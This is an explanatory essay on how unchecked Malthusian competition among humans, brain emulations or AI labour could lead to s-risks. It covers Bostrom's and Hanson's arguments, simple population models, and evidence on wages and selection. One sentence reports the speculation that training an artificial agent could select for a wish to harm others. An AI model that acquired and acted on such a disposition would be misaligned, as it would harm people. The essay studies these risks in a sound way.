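# Competition, Malthusian selection and the risk of vast suffering

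## The argument in outline

In Malthusian selection, a population grows until resources run short, and the types that multiply fastest on the fewest resources come to make up nearly all of it. Several economists and philosophers have asked what this process would do among humans, artificial minds or whole civilisations if nobody could stop it. Some think it could gradually remove most of what makes life worth living. A worse possibility is that it would leave vast numbers of beings suffering.

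Competition has pushed history in directions people did not choose. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as an example. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" for any future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition, and Assadi notes that writers disagree about how well its inhabitants would live.

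Most people alive today are richer and live longer than nearly all of their ancestors, which looks like a counterexample, but Assadi gives two reasons not to rely on it. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then pull it back down to subsistence. Second, technology has changed so fast recently that selection among institutions has not had time to run its course at any one technological level, and a slowdown would give it that time. Neither reason shows that the process will resume, but they make two centuries of rising prosperity rather weak evidence that it won't.

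### Terms

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible event or development that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. The founding definition comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group mainly concerned with such risks. The definition refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", with significance measured against the total suffering expected in the future. Meat producers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, but Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) does not count factory farming as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude.

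An s-risk also differs from an existential risk, which threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but it could happen without astronomical suffering. Conversely, an s-risk need not be an existential risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. About one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so the future would keep almost all its potential, but the event would still be an s-risk.

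A world is multipolar if it contains several independent powers and none above them. Its opposite is a singleton, which *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) defines as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) adds that a singleton's powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and effective control over the major features of the world it governs.

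Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent, organisation or value system increases its numbers or resources relative to others. A fitter type is not necessarily a better one. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

An emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain. The economist Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, calls it an upload and compares making one to porting a program to a new kind of computer. Engineers would need a good model of each small unit of the brain and a record of how the units in one person's brain connect, but they would not need to know how the whole produces thought. Emulations matter for questions about selection because anyone with the hardware can copy them. A newborn human takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, while a copied emulation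 can start work at once with the skills and values of its original.

### The six claims

The argument that competition leads to vast suffering rests on six claims:

1. Agents vary, and they pass on their traits.
2. Their numbers grow until resources run short.
3. The traits that produce welfare cost fitness, so competition removes them.
4. The agents that remain, or the minds they use, are conscious and suffer.
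5. The number of these suffering minds is astronomical.
6. Only a single world authority can prevent this.

An "agent" here is anything that can hold resources and make more of its own kind, including people, emulations, firms, states and civilisations. Claims 1 to 3 apply the ordinary logic of natural selection to such agents, and all of them appear in Bostrom's paper. Selection can act on agents because they vary and pass on their traits. It grows stronger as resources become scarce and population approaches the Malthusian condition, in which average income is only just enough to sustain the people who exist. According to claim 3, selection then favours agents that spend no time or resources on pursuits such as friendship or play, because they have more left for growth. This holds unless those pursuits somehow contribute as much to growth as they use up, so claim 3 depends on whether they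 do.

Claim 4 could come true in two ways. The surviving agents might suffer themselves, or they might be comfortable or feel nothing while running other minds as workers, test subjects or simulations whose pain they do not bother to prevent. In the second case, the suffering occurs because competition has removed the agents' concern for the welfare of others, whether or not the agents themselves are happy.

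The scale in claim 5 would turn a bad outcome into an s-risk. DiGiovanni bases the large numbers on space settlement and digital minds, which could together support populations far larger than all the humans and animals on Earth today. This is in tension with claim 4, because digital minds are by far the easiest way to reach astronomical numbers, but philosophers disagree about whether software can suffer. If it can't, the numbers would have to come from biological beings, which multiply more slowly and are harder to move between stars.

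The conclusion that vast suffering lies ahead depends on claims 1 to 5 but not on claim 6, which is about the remedy. If claim 6 is false, the danger may be just as real, but there would be more than one way to avoid it. Bostrom supports claim 6 by arguing that any smaller power that protected welfare at home would fall behind rivals that did not. Assadi names two other conditions that could in principle stop the process, which are strong coordination among several powers and a military advantage for defenders so large that each power can safely ignore its competitors.

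Bostrom does not claim that the bad course will happen. He argues that if the future rewards such agents by default, humanity can avoid long-term disaster only by taking control of its own evolution. He sees no strong reason to believe or reject that condition. In Hanson (2008), the outcome similarly depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can reason confidently from selection because coordination in the biological world is only local, within a body or a tribe. A species that coordinated on a larger scale would be harder to predict in this way.

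### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument comes from the political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834). As Bostrom summarises him, Malthus held that higher wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, who would drive wages down again unless something checked population growth. Hanson's 1994 essay applied this to emulations, whose rapid copying would bring back both falling wages and the evolution of values. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applied selection to space settlement, where the fastest sustainable colonists come to dominate the frontier. Bostrom, who had circulated a draft in 2001, drew on both and added the case for a singleton. The s-risk literature is more recent, and the Center on Long-Term Risk credits the term, in essence, to a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik. The Center published its own essay in 2016, and Baumann published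 a classification of s-risks in 2018.

### Three end states

There is a gap between the two lines of writing, because Bostrom's paper ends in a world without value, which need not contain any misery. In one of his two scenarios, emulations outsource more and more of their mental functions until no conscious being is left. The economy is rich and full of structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but there is nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". In the other scenario the workers may still be conscious, but unending drudgery has crowded out humour, love, art and everything else that people enjoy for its own sake. He describes that world as radically impoverished, but does not say that its workers are in torment, or even that they would rather not exist.

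His argument doesn't need to settle what the agents that maximise fitness feel. He compares them to a fire, which consumes resources that others would have put to better use. The loss is the same whether the agents feel nothing or feel mildly bored. But whether the outcome is an s-risk depends on what they feel, so claim 4 needs its own argument. Even if claims 1 to 3 are all true, the world could end up in any of three states.

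The first possibility is a world with no minds, where whatever replicates best has no experiences. Such a world would be an existential catastrophe on most views, but it would contain no suffering.

Another possible outcome is a world of minds with tolerable lives. Hanson expects something like this from emulations. Wages fall, but the emulations that multiply are copies of people who value life even when it is hard or short. In his central example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Hanson concludes that the poverty of heavily copied emulations would not be bad from their own point of view, since they chose many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents today choose children over leisure. This conclusion depends heavily on that choice being free. Hanson himself mentions that thieves might steal a single copy of an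 emulation and torture millions of its duplicates into working as slaves.

In the remaining end state, most minds, or at least an astronomical number of them, have lives in which suffering outweighs everything good. Poverty and hard work are not enough to produce this outcome, because a mind can be poor and busy without being miserable. There must also be some reason to think that competition produces minds that feel bad, or at least that it gives nobody a motive to prevent bad feeling. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Darwinian evolution as a precedent, since it operates without concern for welfare and has already filled nature with suffering animals. The Center calls this weak support, which seems right. The precedent shows that blind selection can produce creatures that suffer, but evolution had only nervous systems to work with, and those who design or copy future minds might have other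 ways to motivate them.

The end states can also coexist. A civilisation of unfeeling machines might run some suffering minds for a practical purpose, and even if these were a small share of an astronomical total, their number would still be astronomical. Showing that most future minds would be content, or that most future activity would involve no minds, therefore does not by itself rule out the s-risk.

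How much the differences matter depends on one's ethics. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would far prefer the empty world to the miserable one, and may even prefer it to a mostly tolerable world with pockets of agony. Someone who sees lost potential as a great loss may consider the empty world nearly the worst outcome. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value as separate disasters because measures that reduce one may increase another.

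### By-products and threats

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal creates a great deal of suffering that nobody is seeking. Those responsible may be indifferent, or they may prefer a painless method in theory but be unwilling to pay for it in practice. His example is again factory farming, where conditions result from the demand for cheap animal products. An agential s-risk involves someone who intends harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or in order to make a threat. A natural s-risk involves suffering that occurs without any powerful agents, such as that of wild animals if they turned out to be common on many planets.

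Competition between rival powers can cause suffering both deliberately and as a by-product, and the two are easy to confuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a conflict between a compassionate faction and a callous one, in which the callous side can threaten to create suffering in order to extort concessions. Such a threat works only on someone who cares about the victims, whereas suffering arises as a by-product when nobody in power cares enough to prevent it. If competition really did strip away all concern for others, by-product suffering would become more likely and threats to harm third parties would stop working, though agents could still threaten to make each other suffer.

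The line between incidental and deliberate harm is not always sharp. DiGiovanni classes slavery as an incidental harm, arguing that slaveholders permitted the suffering without aiming at it, but makes an exception for corporal punishment. DiGiovanni also raises the possibility that training an artificial agent could select for a wish to harm others, in which case selection would produce deliberate cruelty.

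The six claims describe agents who cause or endure suffering as a by-product, because avoiding it would slow their growth. They do not cover threats between rival powers, which belong to the theory of bargaining and war. A person could reject all six claims and still have good reason to fear such threats.

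## How cheap copying drives incomes down to subsistence

The argument's economic claim is that the population grows until average income barely covers the cost of staying alive. A one-equation model is enough to derive this.

### A small Malthusian model

Suppose that N minds share a fixed stock of resources R, such as land or energy, and a level of technology A. Each mind has an income of

y = A(R/N)^a

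The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how sharply income falls as the population grows. If *a* is 0.5, quadrupling the population halves everyone's income. Each mind costs an amount *c* to keep going, which covers food and shelter for a human, or hardware and electricity for software. The only other rule is that the population grows while *y* is above *c* and shrinks while *y* is below it.

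Wherever the population starts, it moves towards the size at which *y* equals *c*. Solving for that size gives

N = R(A/c)^(1/a)

Better technology raises N, but income always settles at *c*. The table shows this for *a* = 0.5, in arbitrary units.

| Case | A | R | c | Population | Income per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Technology doubles, population not yet changed | 20 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 2 |
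| Technology doubled, population settled | 20 | 100 | 1 | 40,000 | 1 |
| Resources doubled, population settled | 10 | 200 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 |
| Running cost halved, population settled | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 40,000 | 0.5 |

Between the second and third rows, everyone is richer for a while. How long that lasts depends on how fast the population can grow, and most of the disagreement about the future is about this. The last row shows a less intuitive result, that cheaper hardware eventually lowers incomes, because a mind that costs half as much to run can survive on half the pay.

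"Subsistence" in such models means the income at which the population holds steady, which can be above the edge of starvation. In the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011), parents spend a fixed share of their income on raising children, and the population is steady when each adult raises one child. If parents spend a quarter of their income on children and a child costs one unit, income settles at four units. If people wanted fewer children at any given income, income would settle at a higher level.

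### Evidence from before 1500

Ashraf and Galor tested the theory on data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If it is right, countries with better land or technology should have had denser populations but not higher incomes per person. They used the time since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a stand-in for technology, because an earlier start gave a society longer to accumulate improvements. They had population figures for 147 countries in 1500 but income figures for only 31, so they compared the effects on population density and income within those 31.

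In that group, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% higher population density and 0.16% higher income per person. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the pattern was similar for the years 1 and 1000.

Some hidden factor might have produced both early farming and dense settlement. To deal with this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated, which should affect later density only through farming. The estimated effect then grew to 2.08% higher density for each 1% increase in the time since farming began, in a sample of 96 countries. They had too little income data to do the same for income.

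The evidence on density is stronger than the evidence on income. With 31 countries, the margin of error around the 0.16% runs from slightly below zero to a little over 0.4%. The income estimates also come from one historian, Angus Maddison, and could not be used to test Malthus's theory if he had filled gaps by assuming it was right. Maddison denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor checked by giving more weight to countries with better income records or larger populations. In both checks, the effect of early farming on income in the year 1000 became marginally significant but stayed below 0.15% for each 1%. Even at the top of the margin of error for 1500, the effect on income would be only about a third of the effect on density. For most of recorded history, technical progress seems to have mainly increased population rather than income.

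### Why incomes have risen since

The same equation explains why incomes rose over the last two centuries. With R fixed, income stays constant when technology grows at *a* times the rate of the population. If *a* is 0.5 and technology improves by 2% a year, the population would have to grow by 4% a year to cancel the gain, and the world's population has never grown that fast. Bostrom explains in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that Malthus's forecast failed because the economy grew faster and the population grew more slowly than Malthus expected. When Bostrom wrote, the world's population was growing at just over 1% a year, and its economy had grown by an average of about 3% a year for three decades.

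Biology is one of two limits on human population growth, since a couple can have about one child a year and children grow up slowly. Hanson thought in 1994 that the economy might soon grow faster than humans can physically reproduce. Wealth per person would then have to rise, at least until someone built artificial wombs or raw materials and new ideas began to run out.

The other is that people do not want as many children as they could have. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because humans evolved a desire for sex and for raising children, but no great desire for reproduction as such. Those desires once produced large families, but with contraception they no longer do.

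This is also the basis of the main objection to applying the model to the future. In the model, population grows whenever there is income to spare, yet in rich countries birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. If prosperous people generally behave this way, prosperity might be stable.

Bostrom replies that low fertility is temporary because human preferences have not had time to adapt to modern conditions. If those conditions stayed the same for long enough, he argues, people would evolve an aversion to contraception or a stronger desire for big families. Cultural change could raise fertility sooner. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that regards high fertility as a blessing and whose women had nine children on average. The group kept growing even though many members left. Hanson similarly calls the shrinking of European populations a temporary aberration caused by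 rapid recent change.

If one person in ten thousand belonged to such a group, and it grew fourfold in each generation while the rest of the population stayed level, its members would be a majority after seven generations. But this assumes that nearly all the children keep their parents' values, and children often don't. Bostrom's figure for the Hutterites rests on studies from 1953 and 1985, which cannot show whether a taste for large families lasts for centuries. The modern environment is also changing, so selection may keep changing direction before it has had much effect. For biological humans, the reply shows that low fertility may not last, but it gives little reason to expect a Malthusian world soon.

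### What copying changes

Both brakes fail for minds that run on computers. Emulations need no childhood, so their population could double in days or less, according to Bostrom. If one emulation and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be more than eight billion after 33 weeks. In practice, the supply of hardware would limit growth, since each copy needs a computer. Hanson's version is therefore more cautious, with the population growing as fast as factories can make new computers and someone can pay for them.

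Preferences no longer limit population growth once minds can be copied, because only a few minds need to be willing. If 999 emulations in a thousand refuse to be copied and the last one has no objection, its copies outnumber the others within ten doublings. Copies start out with the original's preferences, so the leakage that makes the Hutterite example doubtful hardly arises. The economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, wrote on the economics site Econlib that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

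A population can grow exponentially, while the volume accessible to a civilisation expanding into space grows at most as the cube of time. One participant made this point in the discussion under *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of chapter 11 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in reply to another's suggestion that such a civilisation could stay ahead of its population.

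The cube arises because settlers who spread out in all directions at a constant speed reach a sphere whose radius is proportional to the time *t*, so its volume is proportional to t^3. The volume grows at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Travelling faster, even at the speed of light, would make the sphere larger but would not change these percentages.

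A population growing by 1% a year therefore outpaces its territory from year 300 onwards. Between years 1,000 and 2,000, the volume would increase eightfold and the population about 21,000-fold if it had enough resources. A population that doubled every year would outpace its territory after just over four years. In the model, settling space increases R, so N can grow too, but at an ever lower rate that a copying population can easily match. Income stays above running cost only by the small margin needed to pay for that growth.

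Technology has limits as well. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay by a research group that studies AI and the economy, gives the example of productivity growing by 1% a year for 30,000 years. Productivity would multiply by about 10^129, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the limits on technology and territory are real, exponential copying must eventually overtake both, though the argument doesn't establish when.

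### The emulation economy

Hanson has described such an economy in more detail than anyone else. In his 1994 essay, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied only if the copy would earn at least some minimum income. As long as contract lawyers earn more than this, she or her copies keep agreeing to be copied, and the new copies compete for the same work until pay drops to the minimum. Copying does not require savings, because a lender can pay for the new hardware and recover the money from the copy's wages.

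If several emulated lawyers follow the same reasoning, pay falls to about the lowest amount any capable one will accept. Many existing lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers overall, and a large fraction of the profession may be copies of one person. Jobs that no emulation is trained for are no safer in the long run, because someone can borrow to make a copy and train it as long as the job pays more than the minimum plus the cost of learning it.

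Hanson distinguishes two points at which copying could stop driving wages down. One is a values limit, where almost no capable emulation thinks a copy worth making at the going wage. The other is a subsistence limit, where emulations on any lower income could not keep themselves running. Wages could fall to the subsistence limit even though few productive people today would agree to work for so little, because most of the growth in the number of emulations would come from the few who did agree. Lenders would also seek out those few as the borrowers most likely to repay.

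Hanson told the technology site Gizmodo that pay for each type of job must fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to attract two productive emulations to compete for the work. The training share can be tiny because it is spread over every copy. If it costs a million dollars to train one lawyer and she is then copied ten million times, training adds ten cents to what each copy has to earn.

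In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within a factor of about four of hardware cost once companies have scanned about a thousand people who can compete for jobs and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Most of the money would go to copies of the thousand or so most productive originals, who would be as exceptional as today's Olympic champions or heads of state. The earliest scans would destroy the brain and would be of people at the height of their careers, while later ones would be of young people, who can still learn new trades.

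Many of these lives would be short. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work. These are copies that start work in the morning and end, or retire to a very slow speed, when the task is done. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, because nobody has to pay for hardware while a permanent worker rests, but whatever a spur learns on the job is wasted. Longer-lasting copies might work twelve hours a day in subjective time. All the copies would be poor in that their pay would barely cover their upkeep, though Hanson adds that they need not feel hunger, pain or exhaustion.

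A typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed, and the economy would double every few weeks. Hanson estimates the doubling time in two ways, by looking at how long factories today would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and by extrapolating from how growth sped up when humans moved from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. If the economy doubled every month, output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. The whole era might last only a calendar year or two, but a typical emulation would experience that as one or two thousand years.

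The extrapolation is the shakiest part because it relies on very few past transitions. Hanson also assumes that brain emulation arrives while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability, which now looks much less likely than it did in 2016. The conclusion about wages requires only workers, emulated or not, that are cheap to copy and good enough to replace the others, so it doesn't depend on the extrapolation or on this assumption.

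### Workers and owners

The model so far has divided all output equally. Suppose instead that some people own the resources and everyone else works for wages. Under competition, a wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which in this model is (1 − *a*) times average income, and the rest goes to the owners as rent. The population now stops growing when the wage, rather than average income, falls to *c*. With the starting values in the table, this happens at a population of 2,500, with wages of 1 each and total output of 5,000, half of which goes to the owners. If technology doubles, the working population rises to 10,000 and wages are still 1, but the owners' income quadruples to 10,000.

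Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* makes the same distinction. In a world where machines are cheap substitutes for human workers, regulation is light and property rights are secure, Bostrom expects human pay to fall to about the price of the substitutes, which may be too little for a human to live on. Capital, in which he includes the machines, would earn all the income, which would be very large. Humans who own capital would become very wealthy, while those who own none would depend on charity or redistribution. Hanson, by contrast, expects the share of world income that goes to wages to rise. The two differ mostly in how they count an emulation's pay, which is a wage if the emulation keeps it and a return on capital if it goes to an investor who owns the emulation.

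Low wages therefore need not make humans poor. Caplan and Hanson agreed, according to a post on Econlib, that the few remaining humans could go on consuming far more than they need while a much larger number of machines earned only enough to subsist. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify. A person who held shares in firms that lend to emulations could stop working and still get richer. For people who had only their labour, he suggested payments funded by a tax on emulations. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

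### What the result depends on

Wages fall to subsistence only if copying is unrestricted. If a cap on copies holds N at 2,500, doubling A doubles the wage from 1 to 2, much as economic growth raised wages in the twentieth century. A minimum wage would also keep pay above subsistence. With A at 10, a legal minimum of 2 would leave work for only 625 minds, so nobody would have a reason to make more. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks this would take a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

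The effect of transfers depends on who can claim them. Suppose that a government takes the owners' entire income and shares it equally among all minds, including new ones. The model then returns to the first row of the table, with 10,000 minds at a subsistence income of 1 each. The population has quadrupled and no one is rich. Bostrom similarly predicts that any guaranteed minimum income scheme for emulations would quickly go bankrupt if they could reproduce without limit. A transfer to a closed list of people, such as the humans alive on a certain date, would not have this effect.

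Bostrom therefore suggests that new minds should receive their resources from their parents rather than from a common pool. This would protect anyone who chose not to copy, since others could no longer multiply at their expense. It would do less to keep average income up. In Hanson's economy, a copy that can earn its running cost pays for itself, with a loan if necessary, so a lineage that likes copying can still expand until its members earn just enough to live on. Most minds would then be poor, alongside a rich minority that had copied little.

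### Wages when AI labour can be copied

Economists have recently been asking similar questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human job. Epoch AI's analysis starts from the point that more workers mean lower wages if nothing else changes. But AI could also build factories and invent things. If machines and every other important input grow along with the number of workers, wages hold steady, and faster invention could even raise them for many years. In the long run, however, investment cannot increase some inputs, such as land or energy. As invention slows, these fixed inputs play the role of R, and adding AI workers and machines together still pushes wages down.

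In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers would die and the shortage would push pay up again. Malthus did not consider that AI might replace workers. If it can, wages could fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be much lower. Epoch AI guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are one author's judgements, not outputs of the model, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer humans.

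Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage, meaning some task that they give up less to do than a machine would. Epoch AI accepts this but argues that although comparative advantage guarantees that people gain from trade, it sets no lower limit on their wages.

Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to predictions that labour's share of income will fall to nothing. One way this could happen is if capital replaced labour perfectly in every task, which he considers an extreme case. His criticism of the most dramatic forecasts is fair, and it matters for humans, who may keep some work that no machine does as well. It has less force for minds that can be copied, because copies are almost by definition perfect substitutes for each other. Pay can also be low without labour's share vanishing. In the worked example above, labour receives half of all income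 at every level of technology, and every worker is still at subsistence.

People might also earn income by making things that customers value because a human made them. The supply of such work is limited, since there is only one of each person, while machine-made goods may become so plentiful that nobody wants many more. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that this demand will slow the decline in labour's share but probably not keep it high, partly because many other goods will also remain scarce and compete for the same spending. Such demand would also protect only those whom customers regard as human. Emulations might gain nothing from it, or a few originals might earn a premium.

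Owning capital may not protect people permanently either. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest at the transition, or their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save the most and invest for the highest long-run return. He thinks a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this. Without one, capital owners also compete with each other, and those who spend their income on living well lose ground to those who reinvest it.

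## How selection removes traits that cost growth

Owners who reinvest their income grow their wealth faster than those who spend it, even if neither group harms the other. Claim 3 of the argument, that competition removes the traits that produce welfare, extends this to anything an agent enjoys or cares about that slows the agent's growth.

### Three conditions for selection

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs in any population where members vary, later members tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, as Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). One of his examples is web browsers. Early ones could display little more than static pages. Chrome's developers added features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and more people downloaded it. People stopped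 using Internet Explorer despite the advantage of Microsoft's monopoly, and Microsoft imitated the better design by building a successor on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Firms, states and value systems can all meet the conditions for selection. Firms differ in their products and methods, which they keep as they expand and which competitors copy. States differ in their institutions and spread them by conquest, settlement or example. Value systems differ in what they require of believers, and they spread through children and converts. A value system can spread while harming the people who hold it. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, whose believers started a war that killed millions of Germans.

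An equation that George Price published in 1970 combines the three conditions:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is how much of a trait an agent has, such as hours of leisure, and *w* is its fitness, measured as the number of successors it leaves. A bar marks an average. The covariance term is negative if agents with more leisure leave fewer successors, and selection then lowers average leisure. The term is zero if all agents have the same leisure or the same fitness. The last term measures how much successors differ from their predecessors, and it can cancel the effect of selection. For example, a group that outgrows everyone else by 1% a year does not increase its share of the population if 1% of its members leave each year to join the others.

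Bostrom accepts that emulations could prevent copying errors by checking every copy against the original before running it, but this would not stop selection. Minds would still change as they learned, added new abilities or shared components with one another, and a society that prevented all such changes would be frozen. Selection could also act on differences in the starting population, which would include some people who would happily give up leisure to multiply.

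### How long selection takes

Suppose that 99% of all resources belong to agents that spend something on friendship, play or kindness. The other 1% belong to agents that spend nothing on these things and therefore grow one percentage point a year faster. After *t* years, the ratio of the faster type's holdings to the slower type's is

F/S = (1/99) e^(0.01t)

| Years | Faster type's share | Slower type's share |
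|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 230 | 9% | 91% |
| 460 | 50% | 50% |
| 690 | 91% | 9% |
| 920 | 99% | 1% |

If one group grows faster than another by *d* per year, its share of the total rises from 1% to 99% in 2 ln(99)/*d* years, which is about 920 years when *d* is 0.01. Very little seems to change in the first century, when there would be the most time to respond.

Selection removes these traits faster when the economy grows faster. If output doubles every month, it grows at a continuous rate of about 830% a year. A trait that lowers its owners' growth rate by 1% of that, or 8.3 percentage points a year, makes the shares reverse in about 110 years. In an economy growing by 3% a year, the same proportional reduction would make the reversal take roughly 30,000 years.

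However, no economy could double every month for 110 years, because it would end up about 10^399 times larger. Growth would have to stop long before then, and afterwards selection would depend on how quickly agents replaced one another. Hanson's emulation era might last only a year or two. In two years of monthly doubling, agents without a trait that slows growth by 1% would go from 1% of the total to about 1.2%. If the trait halved growth, they would go from 1% to about 99% in a little over two years. A short burst of growth would therefore remove traits that slow growth a lot, such as a refusal to be copied. Traits that slow growth only slightly would be almost untouched, and would be at risk mainly if competition continued long after growth stopped.

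Bostrom points out that a power that expects to lose ground because of its way of life may give up that way of life in advance. The effects of selection could then appear long before differences in growth rates would have produced them.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom describes two ways in which selection could remove what people value. In the first, which he calls "mindless outsourcers", researchers learn to isolate parts of emulated minds, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and to connect parts from different minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An emulation that needs to do its accounts can rent an arithmetic module, and eventually it can hire another module to examine its goals and make its decisions. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, like people who grow their own vegetables,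 but they are less efficient and fall behind. Consciousness may disappear without anyone choosing to abolish it, leaving only a network of modules.

This requires modules that can be easily separated and recombined. Bostrom acknowledges that they might work well only when tailored to one another, in which case the best unit could still be about as complex as a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to expect this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also requires that the network not be conscious. Bostrom compares it to a corporation, which most people assume has no feelings beyond those of its staff. The comparison makes it plausible that something complex and productive could feel nothing, but it doesn't show that a network of modules would. If the network were conscious, it would matter whether its experiences were good or bad.

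In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers remain conscious, but they do nothing except repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humans enjoy jokes, sport and conversation because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom questions whether these dispositions will go on helping, but he does not show that they won't. If play makes minds more inventive, or friendship makes them more reliable, workers who have these things could be the most productive, and selection would preserve play and friendship.

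Bostrom argues that evolution's path from simple replicators to creatures that fall in love and write music should not reassure us much, because we would see a successful record even if success were very rare. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone could think about its history, everyone who did think about it would live on the remaining 0.1%. This is a good reason to doubt the record as evidence that intelligence was likely to arise. The argument is weaker when applied to how competition affects intelligent creatures, because observers could have evolved without humour or affection and still wondered about their past.

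### Costly display

Many species devote a lot of resources to things with no direct use. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a reliable sign of health, and some human art and luxury may work the same way. If future agents also need to prove their qualities, competition might preserve music and poetry as a way to do so.

Bostrom doubts this, partly because much of the display in nature is about attracting mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. Advanced agents would probably also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make display largely unnecessary. Finally, future signals might use up a lot of resources without being valuable in themselves. The Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, held ceremonies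 in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

The point about auditing is the most important of these because it applies even to agents that still need to impress one another. But it holds only if an auditor can verify the qualities that matter. Imagination is harder to inspect than wealth, so an agent that wanted a creative partner might still ask for a poem.

### Two senses of being outcompeted

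Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and pursuits valued for their own sake "eudaemonic". Rivals could outcompete them in two senses. Eudaemonic agents might lose what they own and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

In the worked example, the slower type grows by 2% a year and the faster by 3%. After 920 years the slower type is tens of millions of times richer than at the start, although its share has fallen to 1%. If total resources are fixed, the same change in shares means that the slower type has lost about 99% of what it had. Bostrom thinks that if property rights were strictly enforced, the eudaemonic agents might lose out only on resources they never owned, but he questions whether they could keep their property. Much more powerful rivals could seize it in a coup, or gradually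 influence governments to pass unfair laws.

He considers even the milder outcome a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would find little reassurance in the survival of some eudaemonic agents, because any vast suffering would probably take place in the growing part of the world that those agents did not control.

### Alexander's multipolar traps

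Scott Alexander made a similar argument for a much wider audience in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name for any process that makes everyone worse off even though nobody wants it to.

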